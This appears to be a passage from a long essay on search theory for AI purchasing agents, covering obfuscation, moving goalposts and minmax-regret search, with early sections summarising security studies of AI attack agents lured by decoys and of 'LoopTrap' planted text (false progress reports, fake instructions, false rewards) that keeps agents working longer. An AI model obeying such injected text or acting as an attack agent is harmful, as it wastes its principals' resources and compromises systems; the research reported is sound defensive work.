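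*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, November 2026) tested decoys that protect a real application. Before an attack, a language model reads the application's source code and plans fake pages, fake credentials and other lures. Once a visitor takes a lure or sends an attack where the plan predicted one, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

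Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without the decoys and in 5 with them. For ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had begun to use by August 2026, the number fell from 20 of 40 to none, although only 31 of the protected runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, it fell from 15 to none. Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but only on the copy. The study did not compare the decoys with simply blocking the same visitors, so it doesn't show how much the deception added.

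On the new tasks, the router typically identified ARTEX after five requests and 20 seconds. ARTEX then kept going for a median of 1,490 seconds, almost its full 1,500-second limit. It spent nearly all that time on a copy where success was worth nothing. This doesn't prove that the lures kept it there, because ARTEX may work until its time runs out anyway. Planning the decoys cost the defender about \$2.00 to \$2.40 per application, and the basic version needed no further calls to a language model during an attack. A version that added new lures during the attack cost another \$1.80 to \$1.90 per run, with no statistically significant improvement.

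ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of the 120 tasks with decoys, and in 20 of those cases it had not found a working attack. In five of its reports, it labeled one item a decoy but presented another planted item as real. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

Roh and colleagues compare those five reports with an earlier finding by Prinos, Brush and Denton, of the security company Horizon3.ai, that models often act on traps they say they have recognised. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the company, describes a test in which researchers showed 21 models lists of files, web requests and similar items, some of them planted as traps, and asked what they would attack. The models chose to attack traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers. When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still chose to attack that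 trap 73.4% of the time. Models that recognised traps more often were no better at avoiding them.

These figures come from a questionnaire, where a wrong choice used up no budget and got nobody locked out, so they may overstate what agents would do in a real attack. They still suggest that a defender can't assume an attacker that notices the deception will leave. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar gap when its search tool failed. The decoys had reduced the human testers' attacks on real weaknesses by 22%, but they had no statistically significant effect on the models' attacks.

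Decoys can't influence an agent that never looks at them. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) found that a small model ignored every decoy in a single session with each of two decoy set-ups, because a real leaked key was within reach and gave it what it needed. Weitzman's rule would predict this behavior.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model as the attacker. It stole the protected records in all 20 sessions with the leak open, in none of the 20 with the leak closed, and in none of the 20 with a fake key in place of the leak. The fake key prevented no more thefts than closing the leak, but it let the defender identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. Both models were far weaker than the leading ones, so stronger attackers may behave differently.

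Decoys can also catch legitimate agents. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent with the correct key came across the planted one, used it instead and lost its access.

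## False signals about cost and remaining work

A supplier can influence the purchasing agent's search without misleading it about what a part is worth, because the agent also has to estimate what the next inspection will cost and how much work is left. The agent stops too early if it overestimates the cost, and goes on too long if it underestimates the remaining work or doesn't realise it has finished.

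### Slow quotes that end the search early

Ellison and Wolitzky (2012) ask why a firm would make its own price slow to find in *A search cost model of obfuscation*. For example, a website can spread the full price over several screens, and a salesperson can talk for half an hour before quoting a price. In their model, all firms sell the same product, and some buyers see every price without spending any time. The others spend a basic amount of time at each firm plus any delay the firm adds, which they discover only after they arrive. They can return to an earlier firm without spending more time.

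When searching is harder, all firms can charge more, so they benefit collectively from wasting buyers' time. But each firm also needs its own reason to do so, and Ellison and Wolitzky found two.

A supplier can sometimes charge more by quoting slowly, because a buyer's search costs can rise with the time already spent. Suppose the manager needs the part soon, so each hour of delay costs more than the last, and $t$ hours of searching cost the purchasing agent $t^2$ dollars in total. If each quote takes an hour, the first costs \$1 and the second \$3. At the first supplier's price, a second quote would save the agent \$3 on average. The agent would only break even by getting one, so it buys. If the supplier raised its price by \$2, the agent would expect to save \$5 and would look elsewhere. But if the supplier also drags out its quote to two hours, the second quote costs $9 - 4 = 5$ dollars,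 and the agent buys at the higher price.

Firms can always use this combination of a higher price and a longer delay while the highest price in the market is below what a monopolist would charge. Ellison and Wolitzky prove that the highest price therefore reaches the monopoly level in every equilibrium. Buyers pay more and spend longer searching. A very slight rise in the cost of time is enough to produce this result. Making the basic part of shopping quicker doesn't help, because firms add enough delay to cancel the gain.

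The time the agent in this example has spent makes its next hour more expensive, so the agent isn't falling for the sunk cost fallacy. AI agents often face costs of this kind. A language model rereads its history at every step, and its provider bills for that text each time. If a supplier pads its page from 1,000 tokens to 20,000, the provider bills for 19,000 more tokens at every later step while the page stays in the history. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats such padding as an attack. As a defence, its harness replaces the history with a short, fixed-format summary whenever the agent finishes a part of its task.

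A firm also has reason to cause delay because buyers use the first visit to estimate how long later ones will take. A homeowner who spends hours getting a quote from one builder may assume that every builder takes that long. Suppose each hour costs the agent \$1, a second quote would save \$2 on average, and quotes in this trade normally take either one hour or three. If they normally take one hour, the agent should get a second quote. But if the first supplier stretches its quote to three hours, the agent expects the next to cost \$3 and buys immediately.

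A buyer who knows that firms add delay can allow for it, but firms still have a reason to add it. If she subtracts two hours from every delay she sees, a firm that adds no delay makes its rivals look faster than they are. Ellison and Wolitzky found that firms almost always add more delay than they need to deter further search. The extra delay lowers prices but leaves both buyers and firms worse off.

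The agent could protect itself by committing in advance to a minimum number of quotes. In the first example, a second quote after a two-hour delay costs \$5. If the supplier had raised its price by only \$1, the second quote would save \$4 on average, so the agent would lose an average of \$1 by insisting on it. But a supplier that knows about the commitment can't use a delay to prevent the comparison, so it has less reason to cause the delay.

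### Moving the goalposts

*Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) studies how to keep someone working longer than they would have chosen. A principal, the economists' term for a person who wants work done, knows how long a task will take. The agent doing the work doesn't, and the principal decides what to tell the agent and when.

Suppose the agent gets 10 for finishing a task, gets nothing for leaving it unfinished, and loses 1 for each hour of work. An easy task takes 6 hours and a hard one takes 14. If the principal says at the start that the task is hard, the agent refuses it, because it would lose 4 overall. If she waits until the agent has worked for 4 hours, only 10 hours remain. The agent would lose 10 by working those hours and get 10 for finishing, so it has no reason to quit. (Assume it carries on when it is indifferent. If she waited any longer, it would strictly prefer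 to finish.) The agent ends up doing the 14 hours of work it would have refused, and loses 4 overall.

Each decision is correct when the agent makes it. After 4 hours, it loses 4 whether it quits or finishes. After 5 hours, it loses 5 by quitting and 4 by finishing. The decision to start can also be correct. If the task is hard with probability $h$, starting earns on average

$$4(1-h) - 4h = 4 - 8h,$$

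so the agent should start only if $h$ is at most 0.5. Once it has started, each hour of work brings it an hour closer to the reward. After $t$ hours without news, carrying on is worth $4 - 8h + t$, so an agent that was willing to start has no reason to stop and reconsider.

The agent ignores its sunk costs throughout, as it should, and that is what the principal exploits.

If the agent is more pessimistic, the principal has to reveal something at the start. Suppose 70 out of 100 tasks are hard. The agent refuses all of them if she never says anything early, and does only the 30 easy ones if she always reveals at the start whether a task is hard. But she can instead identify 40 of the hard tasks at the start and say nothing about the other 60. Each of those is equally likely to be easy or hard, so the agent starts and finishes all 60. The first disclosure in Ely and Szydlowski's optimal policy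 works the same way, by making the agent optimistic enough to begin.

The principal can also keep the agent working after it has finished. Liu (2021) notes in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* that this can happen in Ely and Szydlowski's model because only the principal knows when the task is complete. Suppose $h$ is 25% and the principal has said nothing by hour 6. If the agent stops, it has a 75% chance of having earned the 10, which is worth 7.5 on average. If it continues until she speaks, it can still finish a hard task, where 8 more hours would earn a net 2. That chance adds 0.5 on average, which justifies up to 40 minutes of work that is unnecessary if the task was easy.

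### A limit fixed in advance

A forward-looking rule compares the remaining cost with the remaining gain at every step. The principal exploits this by not revealing how much work remains until the comparison favours finishing. An agent that has set itself a 6-hour limit doesn't make the comparison. If it learns after hour 4 that 10 hours remain, it stops because finishing would exceed the limit.

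The table shows what the agent earns, with the averages for $h = 25\%$.

| | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal reveals the difficulty at the start | 4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| No limit, principal reveals it after hour 4 | 4 | −4 | 2.0 |
| Six-hour limit, principal reveals it after hour 4 | 4 | −4 | 2.0 |
| Six-hour limit, principal never reveals it | 4 | −6 | 1.5 |

The limit helps the agent only if it changes the principal's behavior, which it can do by changing what she gains. If she benefits only from finished tasks, she can't get this agent to finish a hard one, so she might as well be honest from the start, and the agent earns 3 on average instead of 2. If she benefits from every hour of work, she will still hide the difficulty, but she gets 6 hours of work on a hard task instead of 14. In that case, the agent should start only if $h$ is at most 0.4.

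The agent also has to keep to the limit when breaking it looks profitable. If the principal reveals after hour 5 that 9 hours remain, finishing would gain the agent 1. But if the agent makes an exception, the principal can get any hard task finished by waiting until hour 5 to reveal its length.

The limit also makes the agent abandon hard tasks when nobody has deceived it. Suppose nobody knows how long the task will take, and the agent discovers at hour 6 that it needs 8 more hours. If it stops, it forgoes a gain of 2. The limit therefore loses 2 on each hard task where nobody was hiding the difficulty, and saves 4 on each one where it leads a principal who would have hidden the difficulty to be honest about it. With these numbers, the limit is worthwhile if more than a third of the hard tasks are of the second kind.

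### Principals who keep their word, and liars

In Ely and Szydlowski's model, the principal withholds information but doesn't lie. She commits to a policy for what she will reveal, which the agent knows. According to Liu, such a commitment can come from a contract that an outside evaluator checks, the principal's reputation, or tests whose results she can't hide.

*Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) applies the idea to a startup that controls what its investor hears about a two-stage project. The startup's commitment comes from the contract and the legal consequences of faking evidence. If the project looks promising, the startup only has to promise to report completion. If it looks less promising, the startup must also promise to tell the investor if the first stage, such as a prototype, isn't ready by a set date. As in the example with 70 hard tasks, the party that pays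 gets early bad news only if it would otherwise refuse to start.

Withholding information costs the principal money when she also pays the agent. *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2025) finds that an agent who knows less works harder but is more expensive to motivate. In the best arrangement in the paper's model, the agent first works non-stop without feedback, then gets full feedback and stops as soon as it reaches a performance threshold.

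An opponent may not need to commit to a long-term policy. In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) study a platform that earns money for as long as someone keeps watching or reading. They prove that the platform always has an optimal policy that it would want to keep following at every stage, because it can't take back information it has already released.

Suppose an answer is worth 10 more to the purchasing agent than a guess, and each page of a supplier's portal costs 1 to read. After each page, there is a 10% chance that the portal gives the answer. However many pages the agent has read, it expects to need another 10, which would cost as much as the answer is worth, so it is always just willing to continue. About 35% of searches last more than 10 pages, and 4% last more than 30. If the portal always gave the answer on page 10, the agent would read the same number of pages on average.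 The supplier benefits more from the random portal if each extra page is worth more to it as the visit gets longer, and more from the fixed one if each extra page is worth less.

All these policies require each message to be true. A liar can tell the agent at hour 5 that 9 hours remain, then repeat that estimate 8 hours later. Each time, an agent that believes the estimate expects to gain 1 by continuing. Its losses have no upper limit, whereas a six-hour limit would cap them at 6.

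A sensible agent should give little weight to claims from someone who can lie freely. If it knows that every task takes either 6 or 14 hours and can check whether it has finished, it can ignore the principal's claims. It can work for 6 hours, check, and work the other 8 if necessary, which earns it $4 - 8h$, the same as when an honest principal moves the goalposts. A lying principal can make it do worse only if it trusts those claims over what it already knows, or has no way to check whether it has finished. Many tasks for AI agents have no such check, so the agent has to judge when it is done.

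### Planted text that makes a task look unfinished

In *LoopTrap* (May 2026), Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested whether an opponent can corrupt that judgment. They planted text in material that an agent reads during its work, such as web pages and documents. The text was meant only to make the agent believe that it still had work to do, not to change its answer or make it leak data.

The researchers ran eight language models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps and tools such as a web browser. They simulated the tools to keep dead links and changed web pages from affecting the results. They divided the number of steps each agent took with the planted text by the number it took without it. Because the tools were simulated, the experiment measured how long the agents worked, not whether their answers were right.

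The planted texts sent four kinds of false signal:

- False reports of progress put completion just out of reach or kept adding new stages. They multiplied the number of steps by about 2.3 on average.
- Pressure to continue, by a factor of about 2.4, came from fake instructions, claims about what experts normally do, and appeals to the effort already spent.
- False requirements made each check depend on another check, or made two steps depend on each other. These had the smallest effect, about 2.1.
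- False rewards praised the agent for continuing or gave it a low score to improve. These had the largest effect, about 2.5.

The appeal to sunk costs had a factor of 2.55, about average for the texts in its group. So an opponent can exploit language models through both the sunk cost fallacy and correct forward-looking reasoning.

The researchers first used ten fixed strategies, then built an automated attacker that tailored the text to each model and task. The attacker used a few trivial questions to test which kinds of signal the model responded to, wrote several candidate texts, and learned from its failures.

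| Model | Fixed strategies | Tailored text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74 | 4.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 4.22 |
| Grok 4 | 3.36 | 4.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.50 | 3.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 3.73 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73 | 3.34 |
| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 2.49 |
| Average | 2.33 | 3.57 |

The largest increase was 25-fold. Gemini 3 Pro was among the models most resistant to the fixed strategies but the most vulnerable to tailored text, so a test with standard texts can make a model look safer than it is.

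The two averages come from different tests. The attacker had 20 rounds for each model and task, with up to three attempts per round. Given the same 20 rounds, the best fixed strategy for each model averaged 2.61, which is a fairer comparison for the 3.57. The opponent in a single run is oblivious, because it has to write the text beforehand and can't watch the agent read it. But to tailor the text this well, it needs a similar agent to practise on first.

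Tasks with answers the agent could check, such as mathematics problems, were least affected. Fake instructions multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics. History questions were the most vulnerable overall, and praise multiplied the steps by 3.71 on them, compared with 1.68 on science. An agent that has verified a calculation has its own evidence that it has finished, but on an open-ended history question it can always find another source to read.

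No later study appears to have repeated the experiment, and all eight models are now well behind the leading ones. Newer models may resist better. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tried ten planted texts based on techniques that had succeeded an average of 25% of the time against six models in a December 2025 study. None worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But that test used different websites and tasks from the earlier study and covered planted instructions in general, so it doesn't settle whether newer models would still keep working too long.

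### Taking the decision away from the agent

Xu and colleagues suggest two defences but did not test either against an attacker who knows about it. A separate program could check the agent's progress against objective criteria before letting it continue. The agent could also track the source of each piece of text and give less weight to claims about progress that come from outside.

A step budget in the harness also stops the agent regardless of what the agent believes, but only if the budget covers the steps that repeat. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops, in 47 projects, that could repeat expensive steps without an effective limit. One program called the model again for as long as the model kept asking for web searches, and each search made the history longer. The program's exit command ended only a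 smaller loop inside the main one. Common agent frameworks already offer step limits, but developers sometimes leave them out, switch them off or apply them to the wrong part of the program. The scan could find only loops visible in the code, so it would have missed an agent that keeps working because of something it has read.

Chen and colleagues' defence combines a budget with an independent check. Before the agent starts, the harness divides the task into parts and gives each part a completion test hidden from the agent. For a purchase, the test might check whether the order is in the company's own database. False claims on a web page that the work is finished or unfinished can't change the test's result, so the check protects against both stopping too early and going on too long.

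Each part gets its token budget once, based on how much similar work used when nobody was interfering. The agent can't renew the budget by retrying or restarting, so an opponent gains nothing by causing errors. If a part fails or runs out of tokens, the harness can try to rescue it from a separate reserve. If the total limit is 100,000 tokens and a fifth is held in reserve, all rescue attempts together can use at most 20,000. Before each model call, the harness sets aside the most tokens the call could use, so the total can't exceed the limit as long as the harness is secure and the model provider enforces the maximum answer length.

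Chen and colleagues report that the system kept token use within its limits under attack and still completed ordinary tasks. They tested it against padded histories, oversized tool results and false errors, but not against the texts from LoopTrap. Their completion test also needs a trustworthy record, such as the one a purchase leaves. An open-ended history question leaves no such record, so the harness can limit the agent's token use but can't determine when the answer is complete.

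## Minimizing the worst-case regret of a search

Weitzman's rule and the rule for repeated passes through the archive both use the odds of finding something, so an opponent who distorts those odds can steer the agent. An agent could instead ignore the odds and prepare for the worst case, but it would then have to decide what counts as worst.

### Why the maxmin rule never searches

Suppose the lead time is worth \$10 to the purchasing agent and only one folder might contain it. The folder costs \$2 to read, and the outside option is worth nothing. If the agent gives up, it gets \$0, whatever the folder contains. If it reads the folder, its worst result is a loss of \$2. The maxmin rule compares only these worst results, so the agent gives up.

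A searcher following the maxmin rule would also give up if the prize were a million dollars or the fee were one cent. More folders wouldn't help, because they could all be empty. Auster and Che therefore set the rule aside for search, and Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, who also study robust search, likewise note that it prescribes not searching. The rule worked better against fake supplier reports because the opponent there could empty only a known number of boxes. Without such a limit, the worst case is always that the space is empty and any search is wasted.

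The statistician Leonard Savage raised a similar objection in the 1950s. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) recounts that Savage pointed out that a maxmin decision maker may ignore even extensive information, and suggested minmax regret instead. Under that rule, an agent that searches an empty archive regrets only the fees, because even an all-knowing searcher would get nothing there.

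### One folder

An agent that always reads the folder has a worst-case regret of \$2, which occurs when the folder is empty and the agent should have given up. An agent that never reads it has a worst-case regret of \$8, the net gain it misses when the folder contains the lead time.

It can do better by randomising. If it reads the folder with probability $\alpha$, its average regret is $2\alpha$ when the folder is empty and $8(1-\alpha)$ when it is full. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $\alpha = 0.8$, where both are 1.6. For a prize $u$ and an inspection cost $c$, the solution is

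$$\alpha = \frac{u-c}{u}, \qquad \text{worst-case regret} = \frac{c(u-c)}{u}.$$

Randomising helps in other choices too. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) cites a proof by the economist Charles Manski that minimising worst-case regret always requires randomising between two actions when either might turn out to be better.

The 1.6 is an average over the agent's random draw, and in a single run the agent's regret can be 2 or 8. A supplier who knows that the agent reads 80% of the time can't raise the average. But a supplier who could foresee the draw would empty the folder whenever the agent was about to read it and fill it otherwise. The average regret would then be $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 8 = 3.2$, and the agent would do better to read every time.

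In the worst case, Nature fills the folder with probability $c/u$, or 20%. Reading it then brings in \$2 on average, which equals the fee, so the agent does equally well on average whether it reads the folder or not.

### Many folders, at most one prize

With several folders, the agent can also read them in the wrong order. The August 2026 revision of Auster and Che's paper covers folders with different costs and lets Nature correlate their contents in any way. Correlation makes search very hard for an agent that knows the odds, but it is easier to handle when minimizing worst-case regret, because at most one prize is enough to produce the worst case.

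To see why, suppose an archive has prizes in several folders, and we remove all of them except the one in the cheapest folder. An all-knowing searcher gets the same payoff as before, because it goes straight to that prize in either archive. The agent can't do better than before, whatever its search plan. It sees the same empty folders up to the point where it would have found a prize. If that prize is gone, it must pay to read more folders or give up with nothing. Its regret is therefore at least as high as it was.

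This argument works for every plan, including any that a randomising agent might draw. Nature can therefore maximise the agent's regret using only archives that contain one prize or none.

### What survives of Weitzman's rule

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the prize is in folder $i$, and let $c_i$ be the cost of reading that folder. As long as the agent keeps searching, it should read the folders in descending order of $p_i/c_i$. This is the same order as Weitzman's, because a folder's reservation value, $u - c_i/p_i$, rises with that ratio.

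However, his stopping test fails. Suppose one folder costs \$2 and contains the prize with probability 18%, another costs \$3 and contains it with probability 27%, and otherwise there is no prize. (These are roughly the worst-case odds for the two costs.) Both reservation values are about −1.2, which is below the outside option, so the agent gives up under Weitzman's test. The agent would lose about \$0.21 on average by reading only the \$2 folder. But if that folder is empty, the chance that the prize is in the other one rises to 33%, and reading it becomes profitable. The expected gain from the second folder cancels the loss on the first, so the agent is indifferent between reading both and giving up.

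The agent should either search the two folders until it finds the prize or read neither, as it should when the supplier hides an order with probability proportional to each folder's cost. Auster and Che prove that this rule holds whenever several folders have the same ratio of probability to cost.

### The optimal rule in small cases

The table shows the agent's regret for different plans when the folders cost \$2 and \$3 and the prize is worth \$10. An agent that plans to read both folders stops after the first if it contains the prize.

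| Plan | Both empty | Prize in the \$2 folder | Prize in the \$3 folder | Prize in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Read only the \$2 folder | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Read both, \$2 folder first | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Read both, \$3 folder first | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Best random mix | 3.30 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 2.91 |

Under the best mix, the agent gives up without reading either folder 34% of the time, reads the \$2 folder first 46% of the time, and the \$3 folder first 20% of the time. If the first folder is empty, it always reads the second. The regret is the same in the first three columns, so Nature gains nothing by choosing one of those states over another. The regret is lower when both folders contain a prize, as the one-prize argument predicts.

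If the folders cost \$1 and \$4 instead, the agent should start with the cheaper one whenever it searches. It reads the \$1 folder with probability 66% and otherwise reads nothing. If the \$1 folder is empty, it reads the \$4 folder with probability 91% and otherwise stops. Its average regret is 3.06 whether the prize is in the first folder, the second or neither.

The agent mixes the order only when the costs are similar. If it always read the \$2 folder before the \$3 one, Nature would hide the prize in the \$3 folder, because the agent would first waste \$2. With costs of \$1 and \$4, the agent wastes only \$1 by starting with the cheap folder. Hiding the prize in the expensive folder also lowers the all-knowing searcher's payoff by \$3, so Nature has less reason to hide it there.

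Auster and Che show that the optimal rule always divides the folders into blocks of similar cost and searches the cheapest block first. The agent may stop at random before it enters a block. Once inside, it reads the folders in random order until it finds the prize or has read them all. It may ignore the most expensive folders.

They give an explicit solution for when the gaps between successive costs stay the same or shrink as the costs rise. Each of the cheapest folders then forms its own block, and the rest form a single final block. Two folders with costs $c_1 < c_2$ form a single block if the prize is worth at least $c_2^2/c_1$ and more than the average cost of finding it by a full search when the hider chooses each folder with probability proportional to its cost. For costs of \$2 and \$3, these limits are \$4.50 and \$3.80, so a \$10 prize meets both conditions. For costs of \$1 and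 \$4, the first limit is \$16, so with the same prize the folders form separate blocks.

With three folders that cost \$1, \$4 and \$5, the rule combines both patterns. The agent starts with the \$1 folder half the time. If that folder is empty, the agent continues 89% of the time. It then reads the other two folders, starting with the \$4 one 69% of the time.

### Why more options lead to less search

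In the last example, the agent's chance of starting a search fell from 66% to 50% when the \$5 folder was added. An agent that knew the odds would never be worse off with an extra folder, because it could ignore the folder. If a regret-minimising agent ignores the extra folder, Nature can hide the prize there. If the agent includes it, a search can cost more and there are more ways to start in the wrong place.

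Auster and Che prove that, within their explicit solution, adding a folder never makes the agent more likely to start, as long as the new folder costs more than the cheapest existing one and the gaps between costs still don't widen.

The effect is easiest to calculate when all $n$ folders cost the same. Suppose the agent starts with probability $\alpha$ and, once it starts, reads the folders in random order until it finds the prize. If all are empty, its average regret is $\alpha n c$. If one contains the prize, the agent reads half of the other folders first on average, so its regret is

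$$(1-\alpha)(u-c) + \alpha\,\frac{(n-1)c}{2}.$$

Setting the two equal gives

$$\alpha = \frac{u-c}{u+\frac{n-1}{2}c}.$$

This is the optimal probability as long as $u > \frac{n+1}{2}c$. If the prize is worth less than that, the agent should never start. With a prize of \$10 and a cost of \$2 per folder, the results are:

| Number of folders | Chance of starting | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
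| 1 | 80% | 1.60 |
| 2 | 73% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.00 |
| 5 | 57% | 5.71 |
| 8 | 47% | 7.53 |
| 10 or more | 0% | 8.00 |

With nine folders, the agent is exactly at the threshold, and giving up is as good as any other plan. With ten, it would read 5.5 folders on average to find a single hidden prize, and would pay \$11 for something worth \$10. The agent gives up even though the archive is certain to contain a prize in the worst case, because it has no idea where to look first.

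Differences in cost help the agent choose where to start, so it can be more willing to search even when every folder costs more. For example, it never starts if three folders cost \$5.50 each, but it starts with probability 22% if they cost \$6, \$8 and \$9, because it can search the cheapest folder first and then stop.

This resembles choice overload, in which people are more likely to choose nothing, or to stay with a default, when they have more options. But choice overload isn't strong evidence that people minimise regret. *Rational Choice Overload* (de Lara and Dean, 2024) shows that a searcher without regret can behave this way if she has to learn how good the options are, if her search costs rise, or if she decides on her search plan in advance.

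### Flooding the archive with lookalikes

Auster and Che write about consumers and online platforms, not sabotage, but their results imply that an opponent could stop a search by adding options. The rest of this discussion of flooding is an inference from their model.

Suppose one \$2 folder may contain the lead time, and the agent reads it 80% of the time. A supplier then adds nine empty folders that look the same and also cost \$2 to read. The agent now never starts searching. The supplier hasn't forged a result or touched the real folder, and it can add the empty folders before the search begins.

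Flooding works only if the lookalikes are cheap for the supplier to make but not too cheap for the agent to read. If every folder costs the same amount $c$ to read, the agent stops searching once the cost of reading them all exceeds $2u - c$, a little less than twice the value of the prize. Cheaper inspection is therefore a defence against flooding. If each folder cost \$0.20 to read instead of \$2, the archive would need about a hundred folders instead of ten to make the agent stop.

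The effect of a single lookalike depends on how much it costs to read. One that costs \$0.10 raises the agent's chance of starting to 83% and leaves its chance of reading the real folder at 80%. One that costs \$5 lowers both chances to 55%. One that costs \$9.90 hardly matters, because the agent almost never needs to consider paying that much for a \$10 prize.

An agent that knew exactly one of ten identical folders contained the lead time would also refuse to search, so this weakness is not unique to minmax regret. But a regret-minimising agent also refuses to search when the extra folders are useful. If each of the ten independently had a 50% chance of containing the lead time, an agent that knew this would earn about \$6 on average by searching, while the regret-minimising agent would earn nothing.

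The agent can resist flooding better if it has good reason to assume that the folders are independent and equally likely to contain the prize, even if it doesn't know that probability. Auster and Che solve this case too. With the same prize and costs, the agent starts searching 55% of the time when there are ten folders and 19% of the time when there are twenty. The chance still falls towards zero as the number of folders grows. But a supplier who plants empty copies violates the assumption, so an agent that relies on it loses its guarantee.

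A better defence is to find something that distinguishes the real folder. Auster and Che suggest that platforms can reduce choice overload by recommending options or making some easier to inspect. For the purchasing agent, a reference number in the company's own accounts could serve the same purpose, but a label that the supplier can write would not, since the supplier could put it on every copy.

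### Objections to the rule

#### It depends on options that were never real

An empty tenth folder can make the agent give up on the other nine. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the choice between two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) notes that critics have recognised this weakness since Savage's original 1951 paper, and finds such violations very widespread under minmax regret.

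One reply is that the agent doesn't know that the tenth folder is empty, so the folder is relevant until the agent can rule it out. Options that could never be the best choice don't affect a decision based on minmax regret, which is why, as *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains, the rule is immune to the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option changes a person's choice between the others. If the agent establishes that a folder contains only invoices, that folder no longer deters it. This reply is convincing when the extra options are there by accident, but a supplier will choose lookalikes that the agent can't rule out.

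Sadler defends minmax regret against the charge that it ignores information as maxmin does. Parmigiani found relevant experiments that a regret-minimising agent would never pay for. Sadler replies that one can always devise some experiment that this agent would pay for, while in some cases a maxmin agent would pay for none. An ordinary expected-payoff maximiser would also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. In the ten-folder example, a regret-minimising agent refuses to read the folders at \$2 each but is willing to start once the fee falls below \$1.82, while a maxmin agent refuses at any positive fee.

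#### It needs commitment

Suppose there are two \$2 folders. The optimal plan starts 73% of the time and always reads the second folder if the first is empty. But if, after reading an empty folder, the agent treats the remaining one as a new problem, it will follow the one-folder rule and continue only 80% of the time.

The two plans differ because they guard against different worst cases. In the original problem, the worst-case odds leave a 22% chance that the second folder contains the prize, which makes it worth reading. In the new problem, Nature can choose the odds again and sets that chance at 20%, which makes the agent indifferent between reading the folder and stopping.

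An agent that knows it will reconsider can allow for this. With two folders, such an agent starts searching 82% of the time under Auster and Che's solution, to compensate for the chance that it will later stop too soon. Its worst-case regret is 2.94, barely above the 2.91 possible with commitment. The difference grows with more folders. With seven, the worst-case regret is 7.67 instead of 7.00, and with eight the agent never starts. A supplier would need only seven lookalikes to keep this agent from searching, compared with nine for an agent that can commit.

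The same problem arises outside search. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows that a researcher who chose a minmax-regret rule in advance may want to abandon it after seeing the data. Lim and Park suggest a way to check whether the rule is still credible. Following it leads to the same choices as believing the worst-case odds and updating them as results arrive. After finding the first folder empty, the purchasing agent can therefore ask whether it is reasonable to act as if the second had a 22% chance of containing the prize. They also propose criteria that remain consistent throughout, but these require beliefs about which results are likely.

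In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) consider whether an agent should keep comparing itself with plans that its earlier choices have ruled out. They prove that doing so prevents reversals if the agent learns nothing new along the way. But in a search, every empty folder is new information, and they show that when the agent learns as it goes, this comparison is not enough to prevent reversals.

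The harness could commit an AI agent to a search plan. It could randomly choose whether to start and in what order to search the folders, then make the agent follow that plan until it finds the prize or reaches a planned stop. The random choices would have to stay hidden from the opponent. Without commitment, the agent needs a rule whose guarantee still holds after every history.

#### Rewards are rarely all or nothing

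A folder might contain something of intermediate value, such as an order for a similar part whose lead time is probably close. The agent then has to decide whether to stop. Auster and Che solve the case of two folders with equal cost $c$, when each reward can be anything from zero to $u$. If $u$ is between $1.5c$ and $4c$, the chance of starting and the worst-case regret are the same as before. The agent reads the second folder if the first reward is below $u - c$.

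If $u$ is more than four times the cost, Nature can exploit a fixed threshold like this one. It can put a reward just below the threshold in one folder and nothing in the other, so the agent searches too long. Or it can put a reward just above the threshold in one folder and the maximum in the other, so the agent may stop too soon. The agent must therefore randomise its threshold as well. In the running example, $u$ is five times the cost, but the change raises the worst-case regret by less than a tenth of a cent, from about \$2.909 to \$2.910.

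Flooding still makes giving up optimal when intermediate rewards are possible and $u \le \frac{n+1}{2}c$. Nature can force a regret of $u - c$ using only empty folders and a single full prize, and allowing more kinds of reward can't reduce the regret it can force. An agent that gives up never has a regret above $u - c$.

All these results require an upper limit on what a folder can be worth, because without one the worst-case regret may have no finite minimum. The agent doesn't need to know any odds, but it does need to know this limit and the cost of each inspection. An opponent can try to influence both. If a supplier convinced the agent that the lead time was worth at most \$5 instead of \$10, five folders at \$2 each would be enough to stop the search.

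## Rules that must hold up after every step

A search plan is dynamically consistent if the agent that chose it at the start still wants to follow it after every possible history. Minmax-regret plans can be dynamically inconsistent, as the search of two folders showed, and so can plans made under the maxmin rule.

### How a good plan goes wrong

*Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel, 2007) gives an example that also works as a coin game. A player knows that the coin comes up heads either one third or two thirds of the time, but not which. She can take \$2.50 before the first toss. After one toss, she can stop with \$3 for heads or \$1 for tails. If she waits for a second toss, she gets \$6 when the two tosses differ and nothing when they match. She follows the maxmin rule.

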